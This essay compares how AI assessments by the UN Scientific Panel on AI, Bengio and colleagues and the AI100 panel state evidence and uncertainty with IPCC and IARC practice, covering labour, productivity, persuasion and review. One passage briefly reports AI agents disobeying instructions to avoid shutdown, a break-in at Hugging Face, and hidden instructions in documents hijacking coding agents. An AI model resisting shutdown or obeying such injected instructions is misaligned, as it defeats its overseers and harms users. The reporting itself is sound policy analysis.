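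The UN Panel's figure of roughly 15% is a relative decline. Suppose employment grew by 2% in exposed occupations and by 20% in the others. Dividing 1.02 by 1.20 gives 0.85, a relative decline of 15%, even though the exposed occupations employ more people than before. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen in absolute terms, by nearly 20% from 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI.

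Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early, descriptive indicators, not causal estimates, though many people who quote them are less careful. The pattern weakens when they account for education, and it is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and higher interest rates or the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom could explain part of it.

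*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied people's actual use of chatbots in Denmark. It used two surveys, in late 2023 and in 2024, which covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. The study linked the answers to administrative records of each person's earnings and hours worked.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in two groups. If A is the average outcome in the group that took up chatbots and B the average in the comparison group, the estimated effect is

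(A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as inflation or a recession. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if the keenest workers adopt chatbots first. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also used differences in whether employers encourage chatbots, which workers control much less than their own use of them.

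Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of generative AI on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations they studied, and their estimates were precise enough to exclude effects larger than 1%. They also found that workers saved only about 3% of their time on average, and that little of this gain reached their pay.

A later abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* lists early-career jobs among the groups with no measurable effect. The possibility that an average across all Danish workers hides a fall among the young therefore does little to explain the apparent conflict between the two studies.

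A better explanation is that the studies compare different things. The Danish method compares adopters with non-adopters. If every software firm hires fewer graduates because it expects AI to do their work, the decline is the same for both groups, and the estimated effect is zero. The American comparison between occupations would detect that decline, but any other trouble that happened to hit exposed occupations and their youngest workers would also be counted as an effect of AI.

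The studies also cover different periods. The Danish estimates stop in late 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT, whereas the American data run well past that point and the gap kept widening. In Denmark, 2024 may have been too early for a similar effect to appear. The UN Panel prefers to explain the contrast by differences between the two countries' institutions. That may be part of the explanation, but neither study tests it, since each looks at one country.

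The newer Danish results make the conflict look smaller, because they suggest that work can change a good deal before average pay does. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) still finds no effect on earnings or hours, but it describes widespread new tasks and a great deal of change inside workplaces. It also finds that people who adopt chatbots move into better-paid occupations where the tools are more useful, though too few have moved to affect average earnings.

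Neither team finds mass unemployment. According to the AI Index, a third of organisations expect AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but large-scale job losses have not appeared in overall employment data. Company announcements are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs. The UN Scientific Panel on AI warns that "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, is a particular problem in the current wave of layoffs. Managers who hired too many people in 2021 have an incentive to blame AI when they cut jobs.

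### Productivity and persuasion

Economists have good evidence that generative AI speeds up some tasks, and very little agreement on what that will do for whole economies. The forecasts that the UN Scientific Panel on AI collected vary enormously:

| Forecast | Projected effect |
|---|---|
| Conservative | Under 1% added to total factor productivity over ten years |
| Intermediate | GDP 5% to 7% higher after ten years |
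| Full automation | Output up roughly tenfold, with sharply lower wages |

Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The panel compares these forecasts with a large survey of experts, whose median for the United States was about 1.2% a year by 2030. The main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote appears to describe it as total productivity growth, which includes everything else that makes an economy more efficient. Over ten years, 1.2% a year compounds to almost 13%. If all of that came from AI, it would be more than ten times the conservative forecast, but if the figure is total growth, AI's share could be small. The figure is too ambiguous to quote in a negotiation until the panel clarifies which it means.

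In the same survey, most of the disagreement remained when the experts assumed the same pace of AI progress. They disagree mainly about how the economy will absorb the technology, so better tests of the models would do little to reconcile their forecasts.

People who expect large gains usually explain why they are hard to see today with the "productivity J-curve". On this account, firms first spend money on training, data and new ways of working, which lowers measured productivity, and output rises only later. Electricity followed this pattern because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors before they gained much from them. The argument is reasonable, but weak results today can't confirm it, because they would also fit a technology that will never deliver much.

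The AI100 panel wrote more bluntly that "AI is not yet paying its way," because the effects do not show in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, Constantin reports. The UN Panel's figures help to explain this verdict. Early in 2026, five large American technology companies were investing at a rate of about $650 billion a year, while leading AI developers were earning about $73 billion. The comparison is rough, because the two groups are different companies and some of the investment has nothing to do with generative AI. The developers' revenue has also grown more than thirtyfold since 2023, and the UN Panel stressed this growth.

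How much generative AI can sway voters is disputed, because the laboratory results are strong but the evidence from real elections is weak. In experiments, extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. One model tuned for persuasion shifted the views of voters who opposed a position by as much as 25 percentage points. False claims worked as well as true ones, and raters judged that 15% to 40% of the claims from such models were probably misinformation.

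But participants in an experiment have agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas voters during a campaign can close the chat, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. An effect that appears straight after a conversation may be gone by polling day.

Real cases provide little evidence about whether generative AI changes votes. Researchers counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, but that count doesn't measure how many people believed them. In one case, callers used a clone of a sitting president's voice to tell people not to vote in a primary election. In Romania, the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election over digital interference, but the dispute is largely about whether a platform promoted one candidate's material, which it could have done without generative AI.

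The UN Scientific Panel on AI gives two accounts of this evidence. In its general findings, it refers to documented cases of deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections. In its closer look at the cases, it notes that some experts contest whether AI-enabled interference took place at all. The second account fits the evidence better. Generative AI can persuade people and campaigns use it, but nobody has shown that it changed the result of an election.

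### What nobody knows yet

At the end of its report, the UN Panel gives seven examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for whole economies
- how AI will affect the labour market
- how far AI helps people outside governments to misuse chemistry and biology
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses, and how much it emits and throws away
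- what the AI supply chain does to the people and places along it, from mines to data labelling
- whether governance measures work
- how effects on individuals add up to effects on societies

The panel's list of evidence gaps does not include control of highly autonomous systems, although the panel elsewhere calls this an unsolved problem. The panel offers the list only as examples, but a delegate who read only that section would miss what may be the largest gap.

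Both assessments find that AI is making dangerous biological expertise easier to obtain, but neither establishes how much easier. This is partly because researchers can test whether a novice answers biology questions better with a model than without one, but cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, practical skill and a motive, and a model may help with only some of these. Past attacks are too rare to provide useful statistics. The companies could not rule out that models would give novices meaningful help, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't show how large the risk is.

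The UN Panel can assess only part of this problem because its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The AI100 panel had no such limit and, according to Smith, concluded that military AI has become "a transformative force in active conflicts". Governments preparing to negotiate should not treat the UN Panel's omission of military AI as a finding that it matters less.

AI agents are known to break their instructions sometimes, and in laboratory tests systems have done so to avoid being shut down. Outsiders can also take control of an agent by hiding instructions in documents and code that it reads. In one set of tests, such attacks got AI programming agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

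Nobody knows whether developers can keep much more capable agents under control, and the UN Scientific Panel on AI writes that reliable methods for doing so are lacking. The panel notes that the usual proposal, having a person check the agent's work, does not automatically improve the outcome, even if the person reviews every step. Nobody has defined "human oversight" in a way that a regulator could measure. This is a problem for Burnham's proposal that humans must always keep control, because governments could sign it without agreeing on how to tell whether anyone had complied.

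The urgency of the problem depends on how fast the agents improve. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. This range reflects real uncertainty, but it is too wide to help governments much in deciding how soon they need an answer.

Evidence on governance is thin. The UN Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics, and found that few measure their real-world effect. Some have no means of measurement, and others record only what an organisation put in. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that has had no disaster has a good framework or has been lucky.

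Data centres are using more electricity and water, and the AI100 panel found that investment in them is straining supplies of energy and fresh water. How much they use is unclear because companies do not measure or report it in a standard way across the life of a system, from making the chips to scrapping them. Gains in efficiency may also encourage more use, which could cancel out some of the saving.

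The long-run effects on people are the hardest to study, because short-run results can be misleading. In a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice than students without AI, but those who had relied on it did worse when tested later. Students with a version designed to give hints did 127% better in practice, and the design reduced the later harm.

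Companion chatbots may pose a similar problem. The UN Scientific Panel on AI cites studies showing that they can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human company does. They may also make some users dependent, and chatbots that agree with everything can reinforce paranoid or suicidal thoughts. At least 24% of American adults already use chatbots for therapy or companionship. Families have sued, claiming that chatbots contributed to deaths, but lawsuits cannot show how often this happens or whether the same products have prevented other deaths. Nobody has followed users for long enough to know how ten years of use affects a person or a society.

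### How findings age

Three of the UN Panel's statements from July 2026 already need updating. The first concerns AI agents that disobey. The panel's main example came from laboratory settings, so a sceptic could say the researchers had contrived the result. Within weeks, the break-in at Hugging Face provided a real case. The July statement was still true, but it no longer described the evidence well.

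The second concerns mathematics. In July the panel relied on a benchmark and a school competition, both of which use problems with known answers. Smith reports that by November the AI100 panel listed mathematics, software and the creative industries among the fields that AI is already transforming. Someone who had read only the July report would know that the models were good at mathematics tests, but not that they were changing mathematicians' work.

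The third was old when the panel published it. The panel cited results from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, to show how well agents do AI research. Agents beat human experts at tasks of up to two hours but did less well at eight. METR had published those results in November 2024. If the length of tasks that agents can manage doubled every 4.6 months, it grew about eighteenfold between then and July 2026. The panel did warn that the results were "a floor, not a ceiling", but delegates couldn't tell from that how far the results understated what agents can do.

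The labour studies have changed too, although they describe the past.

| Date | United States: relative decline for exposed workers aged 22 to 25 | Denmark: effect on earnings and hours |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | | None found; excludes more than 1% |
| August 2025 | 13% | |
| January 2026 | 16% | |
| March 2026 | | None found; excludes more than 2% |
| July 2026, in the UN report | Roughly 15% | Near zero |
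| August 2026 | 19% | |

The first American figure comes from the original version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, and the second from a later version that Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined. The last comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which reported that the gap had widened. That paper appeared six weeks after the UN report, so the panel could not have known about it. The panel cited the 2025 version of the Danish study, though it could have used the March version, which has a wider margin of error and much more about how work is changing.

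A statement that models cannot do something may be out of date as soon as a company releases a new model, whereas a correct report that a model has done something, such as finding a flaw in OpenBSD, remains true. The list of limitations in the UN Panel's executive summary, which includes "executing complex or multi-step projects", is therefore among the least durable parts of the report. The panel could help readers by giving a date and a model's name for every limitation. Shares of computing power change more slowly, because a government or company that wants a larger share has to build data centres and obtain chips for them.

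Forecasts go out of date fastest, and the AI100 panel and the UN Panel seem to disagree in theirs. In July the UN Panel found that progress had not slowed and might be accelerating. In November the AI100 panel concluded that scaling, the practice of building models with ever more data and computing power, was running into shortages of both. Constantin's article had a headline about scaling "running out of road".

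The two findings conflict less than the headline suggests, because the UN Panel was describing results and the AI100 panel was describing one way of getting them. Both panels expect developers to rely more on letting models reason for longer before they answer, and the UN Panel also mentions shortages of energy and good data. Bengio and colleagues had found in February that more computing power in training was still producing better models, so the two differ somewhat on how much further scaling can improve models. But the AI100 panel did not predict a halt, and wrote that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

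The AI100 panel had reason to be careful, because its predecessors had underestimated the technology. Wooldridge gave a talk on the report in November. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which announced it, said the talk would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and examine why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. Those insiders had years of experience and no obvious reason to play the technology down. A government that had planned around their forecast would have been unprepared for ChatGPT in 2022.

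## How uncertainty is stated

An expert who calls something "likely" may mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance, and a government would prepare differently for each. The IPCC therefore gives its authors calibrated language, a set of terms such as "likely" and "high confidence" with fixed meanings. The two AI assessments mostly rely on careful prose, which takes less work to write but is harder to check.

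### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's rules for stating uncertainty take up only a few pages. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) refined the advice given to authors for the two previous reports. The IPCC still uses it, and *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), written for a workshop in February, cites it as the source of the panel's confidence statements.

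The first scale, confidence, expresses how valid the authors think a finding is. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results. The authors then rate the agreement as low, medium or high, and use both ratings to choose a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high.

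No formula converts the ratings for evidence and agreement into a confidence level. Two teams could reasonably assign different levels to a finding with medium evidence and high agreement, although more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors publish those two ratings and assign no confidence level. They should use "low" and "very low" confidence only for matters of major concern, and explain why they are reporting those findings.

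The second scale, likelihood, ties words to percentages.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so any outcome that is very likely is also likely. "About as likely as not" means a probability near 50%, and authors must not use it to mean that they don't know. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an exact range, such as 90–95%, to any of these terms when authors know enough to give one.

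The confidence and likelihood scales measure different things. Someone about to toss a fair coin can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they need not mention the confidence. If they give a likelihood with lower confidence, they state both. In 2013, for example, the IPCC estimated that if carbon dioxide doubled, the planet was likely to warm by 1.5°C to 4.5°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to warm by more than 6°C (medium confidence). It considered warming above 6°C improbable, but was less confident in that judgement than in the likely range.

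The choice of scale depends on how much the authors know. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six cases. The AI findings in the last column are illustrations, and no assessor has sorted them this way.

| What the authors know | What they should report | An AI finding of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or the process behind it is poorly understood | The ratings of evidence and agreement only | Whether developers can control much more capable agents |
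| The direction of an effect, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise the ratings | AI makes dangerous biological expertise easier to obtain |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise the ratings | More than a billion people use conversational AI every week |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | The time in which agents' task length doubles |
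| The probability of an event | A likelihood | The chance that a given agent finishes a one-hour programming task |
| A whole probability distribution | The distribution, including its extremes | Experts' forecasts of productivity growth |

Two further rules would be useful to anyone writing about AI. Authors should grade a finding separately from any other finding it depends on, because a consequence can be almost certain even when its cause is not. Every graded finding also needs a "traceable account" in the chapter that describes the evidence and explains how the authors reached their judgement.

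*Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, cites critics who have found that authors apply the rules inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. The traceable accounts have not fully solved these problems. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) write that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement and not on a process that someone else could repeat. Mastrandrea, who led the work on the original note, is a co-author. They want authors to base the grades on systematic reviews, which collect and weigh all the studies on a question by a published method. This would be hard to do in an assessment of AI, where many questions have only a handful of studies.

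### Whether readers understand it

A scale works only if readers understand its words as the authors meant them. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few slightly altered, and estimated the probabilities that the report's authors had in mind.

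Budescu and colleagues divided the volunteers into four groups. The first saw only the sentences. The second could open the IPCC's table at any time. The third saw the IPCC's range beside each term, and the fourth saw a narrower range within it.

Among people who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, close to the IPCC's threshold of 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers put the term below 70%. Readings at the low end of the scale were much further from the IPCC's meaning. The median for "very unlikely" was 33%, while the IPCC means less than 10%. Budescu and colleagues had turned some of the "unlikely" sentences into double negatives, which might have confused people, but they found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term.

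Being able to look at the table helped only slightly. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more. The median estimate for "very likely" rose to 90% and for "very unlikely" fell to 17%. Across the four terms, the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41%.

Because the first test covered only a university town, the team repeated it with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the design. Everyone read eight IPCC sentences. Half the experiment followed the IPCC's practice of using words in the text and providing a table of their numerical meanings, and the other half put the numbers beside the words.

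| Term | Estimates within the IPCC's range, words and table | Estimates within the range, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers alongside the terms roughly doubled the rate of correct readings for the extreme terms, but most people still misread them. Budescu told SciDev.Net that people's own opinions of the events may have influenced their estimates. An earlier survey of Americans by his team had found that readings varied with ideology and with views about climate change. AI is becoming a partisan subject too, so readings of an AI assessment may vary in the same way.

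These were members of the public, and diplomats might do better. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, told Verma and colleagues that he saw no reason to change the system, because officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had raised a serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the officials understood the terms, because someone who reads "very likely" as 70% has no way of noticing the mistake.

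The misreading also hides progress in the science. On whether people are causing global warming, the IPCC moved from "likely" in 2001 to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. But Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public put "very likely" at 62% on average, which is below the IPCC's minimum for plain "likely". Many readers would therefore have missed the stronger wording. In 2021 the IPCC stopped using a likelihood term for this finding and called human influence "unequivocal", which the guidance note allows when the evidence is overwhelming.

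Another option is to change the definitions to match how people use the terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built a scale from the meanings that Americans gave the terms. In one version "very likely" began at 65%, in another at 75%. British and Australian readers' estimates then fell within the right range 40% to 50% of the time, compared with about 26% under the IPCC's definitions. But a range of 65% to 100% is too wide to be much use to a government. Changing the definitions would also give the words different meanings from those in decades of earlier reports.

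Officials also have reason to want numbers because other documents they read, such as intelligence briefings, use the same words for different probabilities. "Likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% at NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. In the scales that Ho, Budescu and colleagues compared, it meant 55–80% to America's National Intelligence Council and 55–70% to Britain's Defence Intelligence. The British range barely overlaps with the IPCC's.

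EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* finds that the research is unanimous in criticising the use of words alone to express uncertainty. An AI assessment should print the number next to the word every time, whatever scale it adopts. This makes the sentences uglier but has almost no other drawback.

### Strong evidence of a small risk

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, grades how strong the evidence is that a substance or activity can cause cancer. It calls anything that can cause cancer a hazard, and uses "risk" for the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. It identifies hazards even when the risk appears to be low.

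BBEMG's *Hazard classification of IARC* lists four groups: Group 1 is carcinogenic to humans, Group 2A probably carcinogenic, Group 2B possibly carcinogenic, and Group 3 not classifiable. "Probably" describes the state of the evidence, not how likely an exposed person is to get cancer.

In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which already contained tobacco and asbestos. Clínic Barcelona's *Processed meat and cancer* reports that many people concluded bacon was as dangerous as smoking. The grade meant only that there was strong evidence that each causes cancer. IARC estimated that each 50 grams eaten daily raised the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, according to Country Guide's *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can*. If, for illustration, 50 people in a thousand would otherwise get the disease, 59 would get it if all thousand ate an extra 50 grams a day. That increase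 matters for public health, but smoking is far more dangerous.

The name of the series may have added to the confusion between hazard and risk. Until 2019 its title referred to the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks". IARC's *Preamble* (2019) records the change to "identification of carcinogenic hazards". The new title is more accurate, but someone who sees only a headline or a list of Group 1 substances will not read it.

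IARC's approach suits AI because assessors often know that something can happen without knowing how often it will, as with the break-in at Hugging Face. Grading the strength of the evidence lets them say firmly that it can happen without guessing how often.

Using these grades for AI could repeat the processed-meat confusion in a worse form. A panel might put sexual deepfakes and cyberattacks by agents in the same top group, since both have happened. The public would then compare two harms that differ greatly in frequency and severity. Each evidence grade would need a separate statement of the size of the risk, even if only to say that the size is unknown.

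### What the AI assessments do instead

Neither the 2026 International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel's Preliminary Report includes a scale defining its confidence terms on its opening page about methods, and neither lists one in its table of contents. Both reports express uncertainty by hedging claims, noting where experts differ, and listing gaps in the evidence.

Hedged prose works well when it explains the reason for the doubt, but badly when the only hedge is a word like "may". The UN Scientific Panel on AI writes in its executive summary that AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some settings. It also writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Because both sentences use "may", a minister reading quickly could miss that the first gives an uncertain measurement of something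 that has already happened, while the second is a forecast whose probability could be 1% or 50%.

Bengio and colleagues are generally more specific, but their terms for likelihood are also ambiguous. They write that AI adoption "likely" remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A climate negotiator would read that as a probability of at least 66%, but could not tell whether the writers meant it that way. The word "plausible", which they apply to outcomes ranging from a slowdown to a dramatic acceleration by 2030, is even vaguer.

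The UN Panel's mandate is to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and its brief on loss of control noted that some experts dismiss the worst outcomes as highly unlikely. But "some experts" could mean three people or half the field. Readers need to know roughly how many experts hold each view, and whether they disagree about the evidence or about what would follow from it.

The list of gaps at the end of the Preliminary Report is the closest either assessment comes to an IPCC grade. By listing AI's effect on the labour market as a gap, the panel did roughly what an IPCC author does by reporting limited evidence and low agreement. But the list is about 30 pages away from the executive summary. Someone who reads only the summary will find confident and doubtful statements side by side in much the same tone.

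There are decent reasons not to copy the IPCC completely. Its rules forbid assigning a confidence level when a process is poorly understood, which is the case for much of what governments want to know about AI. The UN Panel also had little time to grade hundreds of findings, but it could define its terms in half a page and grade only the ten or twenty findings in the executive summary. Grading those would make the panel decide which of them it really believes.

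### One finding, stated four ways

According to one study cited in the UN Panel's summary, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can finish has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel adds that if this continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. That forecast should get a very different confidence grade from the measured trend.

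Start with the trend. If an agent can finish tasks of length L₀ today, and the length doubles every d months, then after t months it can finish tasks of length

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d).

If the doubling time is seven months, the length grows about 11-fold in two years. If it is four months, the length grows 64-fold. A range of doubling times that sounds fairly narrow therefore produces a sixfold difference in length after two years, even if the trend continues.

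The range probably combines METR's two rates, the slower one up to late 2024 and the faster one since, but many readers will take it as a margin of error around a single rate. A calibrated statement would give the two rates separately, with the period each covers.

An IPCC author would then rate the evidence. "Medium evidence" seems fair, because the measurements are careful but come mainly from one organisation and one kind of work. Agreement is higher, since many other tests also show agents improving quickly. The author might have high confidence that task length has grown steeply and medium confidence in the doubling time.

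The rule about conditional findings applies to the forecast. Going from an eight-hour working day to a 40-hour working week takes log₂(40/8), or about 2.3 doublings, which is 9 to 16 months at the measured rates. That arithmetic needs no grade, but whether the trend will hold for 16 months is uncertain. It has held for several years, but experts disagree about how soon shortages of data and energy will slow it. The author would probably report limited evidence and low agreement, and assign no confidence level.

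IARC's system does not fit a trend, because it grades only whether something can happen. The closest statement would be that there is sufficient evidence that agents can carry out long software tasks without help. That is true and well supported, but it leaves out the speed of change, which is what a government with a two-year legislative process most needs to know.

The grades in the first two rows below are illustrations, and neither the IPCC nor IARC has assessed this finding. The last two rows paraphrase the published AI assessments.

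| System | Measured trend | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Task length has grown steeply (high confidence), doubling every four to seven months (medium confidence) | Whether this will continue: limited evidence, low agreement |
| IARC | Sufficient evidence that agents can finish long software tasks unaided | None |
| Bengio and colleagues | Agents reliably finish some half-hour tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier | Slower, steady or much faster progress by 2030 are all plausible |
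| UN Scientific Panel on AI | One study finds a doubling every four to seven months | If this continues, tasks of days or weeks "soon" |

Bengio and colleagues use a stricter standard of success, but their figures imply a similar speed. An increase from under ten minutes to half an hour in a year is more than threefold, which means a doubling time of less than about eight months.

The UN Panel identifies its evidence as a single study and makes its forecast conditional, so a careful reader can separate the two. But it gives no view on whether the condition will be met. A less careful reader will remember "soon" and "weeks", and could repeat them in a speech as a finding of the United Nations.

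### Outcomes that are unlikely but severe

A government insuring against disaster cares less about the most probable outcome than about the tails, the improbable values at either end of a distribution. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss of 10, the same as a certain loss of 10. Authors who report only their central estimate omit the improbable loss. The guidance note therefore encourages IPCC authors to describe the tails, with numbers where possible.

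It was written three years after the IPCC had shown how hard it is to state uncertainty clearly. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. The range left out any future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to model it. The IPCC said so, and declined to give an upper bound. But 59 was the highest number in the table, and an engineer planning a sea wall could easily have taken it for the worst case. It was also lower than the 2001 report's highest figure, 88 centimetres, so the danger seemed to have shrunk.

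The scientists gave a number for the part of the sea-level rise that their models covered, because they could agree on it. They could not agree on the ice, which was potentially the most dangerous part, so they gave it a few sentences. They hid nothing, but this is the tendency that Bommasani warned about in groups that seek consensus.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The limits of consensus* (2007) that consensus had been valuable when governments doubted the basic science, but that by then governments needed a full account of the uncertainty more. Budescu and colleagues summarise their proposal as a call for future assessments to concentrate more on structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the models are built correctly. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that experts tend to underestimate this kind of doubt, and warn that groups converge on a shared view and then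 become overconfident in it.

Climate assessors also seem to err on the side of caution. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared earlier projections with outcomes and found that scientists had underestimated some key changes and overestimated less often. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that scientific habits of restraint and scepticism were partly responsible. They used selected cases, including Arctic ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet, so the finding doesn't establish how large the bias is across the field.

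A high standard of proof has a similar effect. Authors who wait until they are 90% sure will raise few false alarms but will stay silent about many real dangers. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* proposes that the IPCC routinely use "more likely than not", which is close to the standard courts apply in civil cases. The guidance note mentions the term only in a footnote.

AI assessors may understate their findings on some questions and overstate them on others, so they cannot correct for bias by making every warning a little stronger or weaker. The AI100 panel's predecessors underestimated how far the technology would go. But AI researchers also have a long record of promising too much too soon, and critics of the UN Panel, such as Tucker and colleagues, complain that it gives catastrophe too much prominence.

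The reader experiments suggest that if the UN Panel called a catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning less than 10%, many readers would take that to mean something like one chance in three, but they would assume the chance was zero if the Panel didn't mention it. The IPCC used better wording in 2021. It wrote that a sea level rise of nearly two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, marked this as low confidence, and explained that the doubt comes from the behaviour of ice sheets. An AI panel could describe severe loss of control in the same way, by naming the capabilities an agent would need, the safeguards that would have to fail, and the quality of the evidence on each.

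### Remedies for AI

Expert elicitation is the most developed way to get numbers when data are scarce. An organiser asks each expert separately for probabilities or ranges, with reasons, and then reports the distribution of answers. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend a simple version for every author team, in which each member writes down an estimate before the group discusses it. Otherwise the first confident speaker may set the range for everyone. The UN Panel could collect such estimates from its 40 members in an afternoon.

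Elicitation can also show where a disagreement comes from. The survey of productivity forecasts found that most of the disagreement came from differing views about the economy rather than the technology, and this finding was more useful than the median forecast.

The objection is that experts' numbers may be worth very little, because nobody has a track record of predicting catastrophes from AI. An average of 40 guesses is still a guess, but it will look like a measurement in a UN report. The UN Panel could start instead with questions that can be answered by its next report, such as how long a task agents will be able to finish, or whether a particular safety test will have saturated. After a few years, readers would know which kinds of forecast the panel gets right. The yearly cycle causes many problems for review, but it is an advantage here because the panel could check its forecasts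 every year.

Scenarios describe possible futures without assigning probabilities to them. In their 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. A government can check whether its plans would still work in each scenario. For example, a duty to report incidents is useful whether progress slows or accelerates, while a fixed limit on computing power might be pointless if progress slows and far too loose if it accelerates. Scenarios help most when experts cannot agree on the odds, which is common in AI.

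A weakness of scenarios is that readers supply the missing probabilities themselves. Given a slow, a medium and a fast path, many will settle on the medium one because it feels moderate. Assessors could make this less likely by listing observable signs that would favour each scenario. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling in less than five months through 2027, that would favour the fast path, while a doubling time of more than a year would favour the slow one. Governments would then have a reason to change their plans without waiting for another report.

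Publishing minority estimates is the easiest remedy, and probably the best for severe outcomes. If nine members of a group put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the tenth puts it at 30%, the median is 1%, and a consensus text would probably call the event very unlikely. The mean is 3.9%, almost four times as high. More importantly, a government would want to know why the tenth member disagrees, since that member may be mistaken or may have seen something the others have not.

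Under the UN Panel's present disclaimer, no member need endorse every point, so readers know that members may disagree but not on which points. The panel could print the full spread of members' estimates for its most serious findings, with a short explanation from those at each end. Newspapers might then quote only the most frightening figure. Members might also shade their answers to suit an employer or a government, since the panel includes staff of AI companies and of a state-owned bank. Publishing the estimates without names would reduce the second problem, though some readers would guess who gave which estimate, because the panel has only 40 members and they are well known.

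## Review, approval and recorded disagreement

Reviewers tell an assessment's writers what is wrong or missing, and the writers decide what to do about it. Governments that approve a text can insist on changes before publication. The IPCC uses both review and government approval. Neither AI assessment needs a government's approval, and the UN Panel did not have time for the rounds of outside review that an IPCC draft gets.

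### From first draft to approved summary

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change went through three drafts. In 2019 the authors sent the first to outside experts. Anyone could apply to review it by declaring some relevant expertise, and 750 people sent 23,462 comments. A year later experts and governments received a second draft, with an early version of the Summary for Policymakers, and sent 51,387 comments. In 2021, 47 governments sent another 3,158 comments on the final draft.

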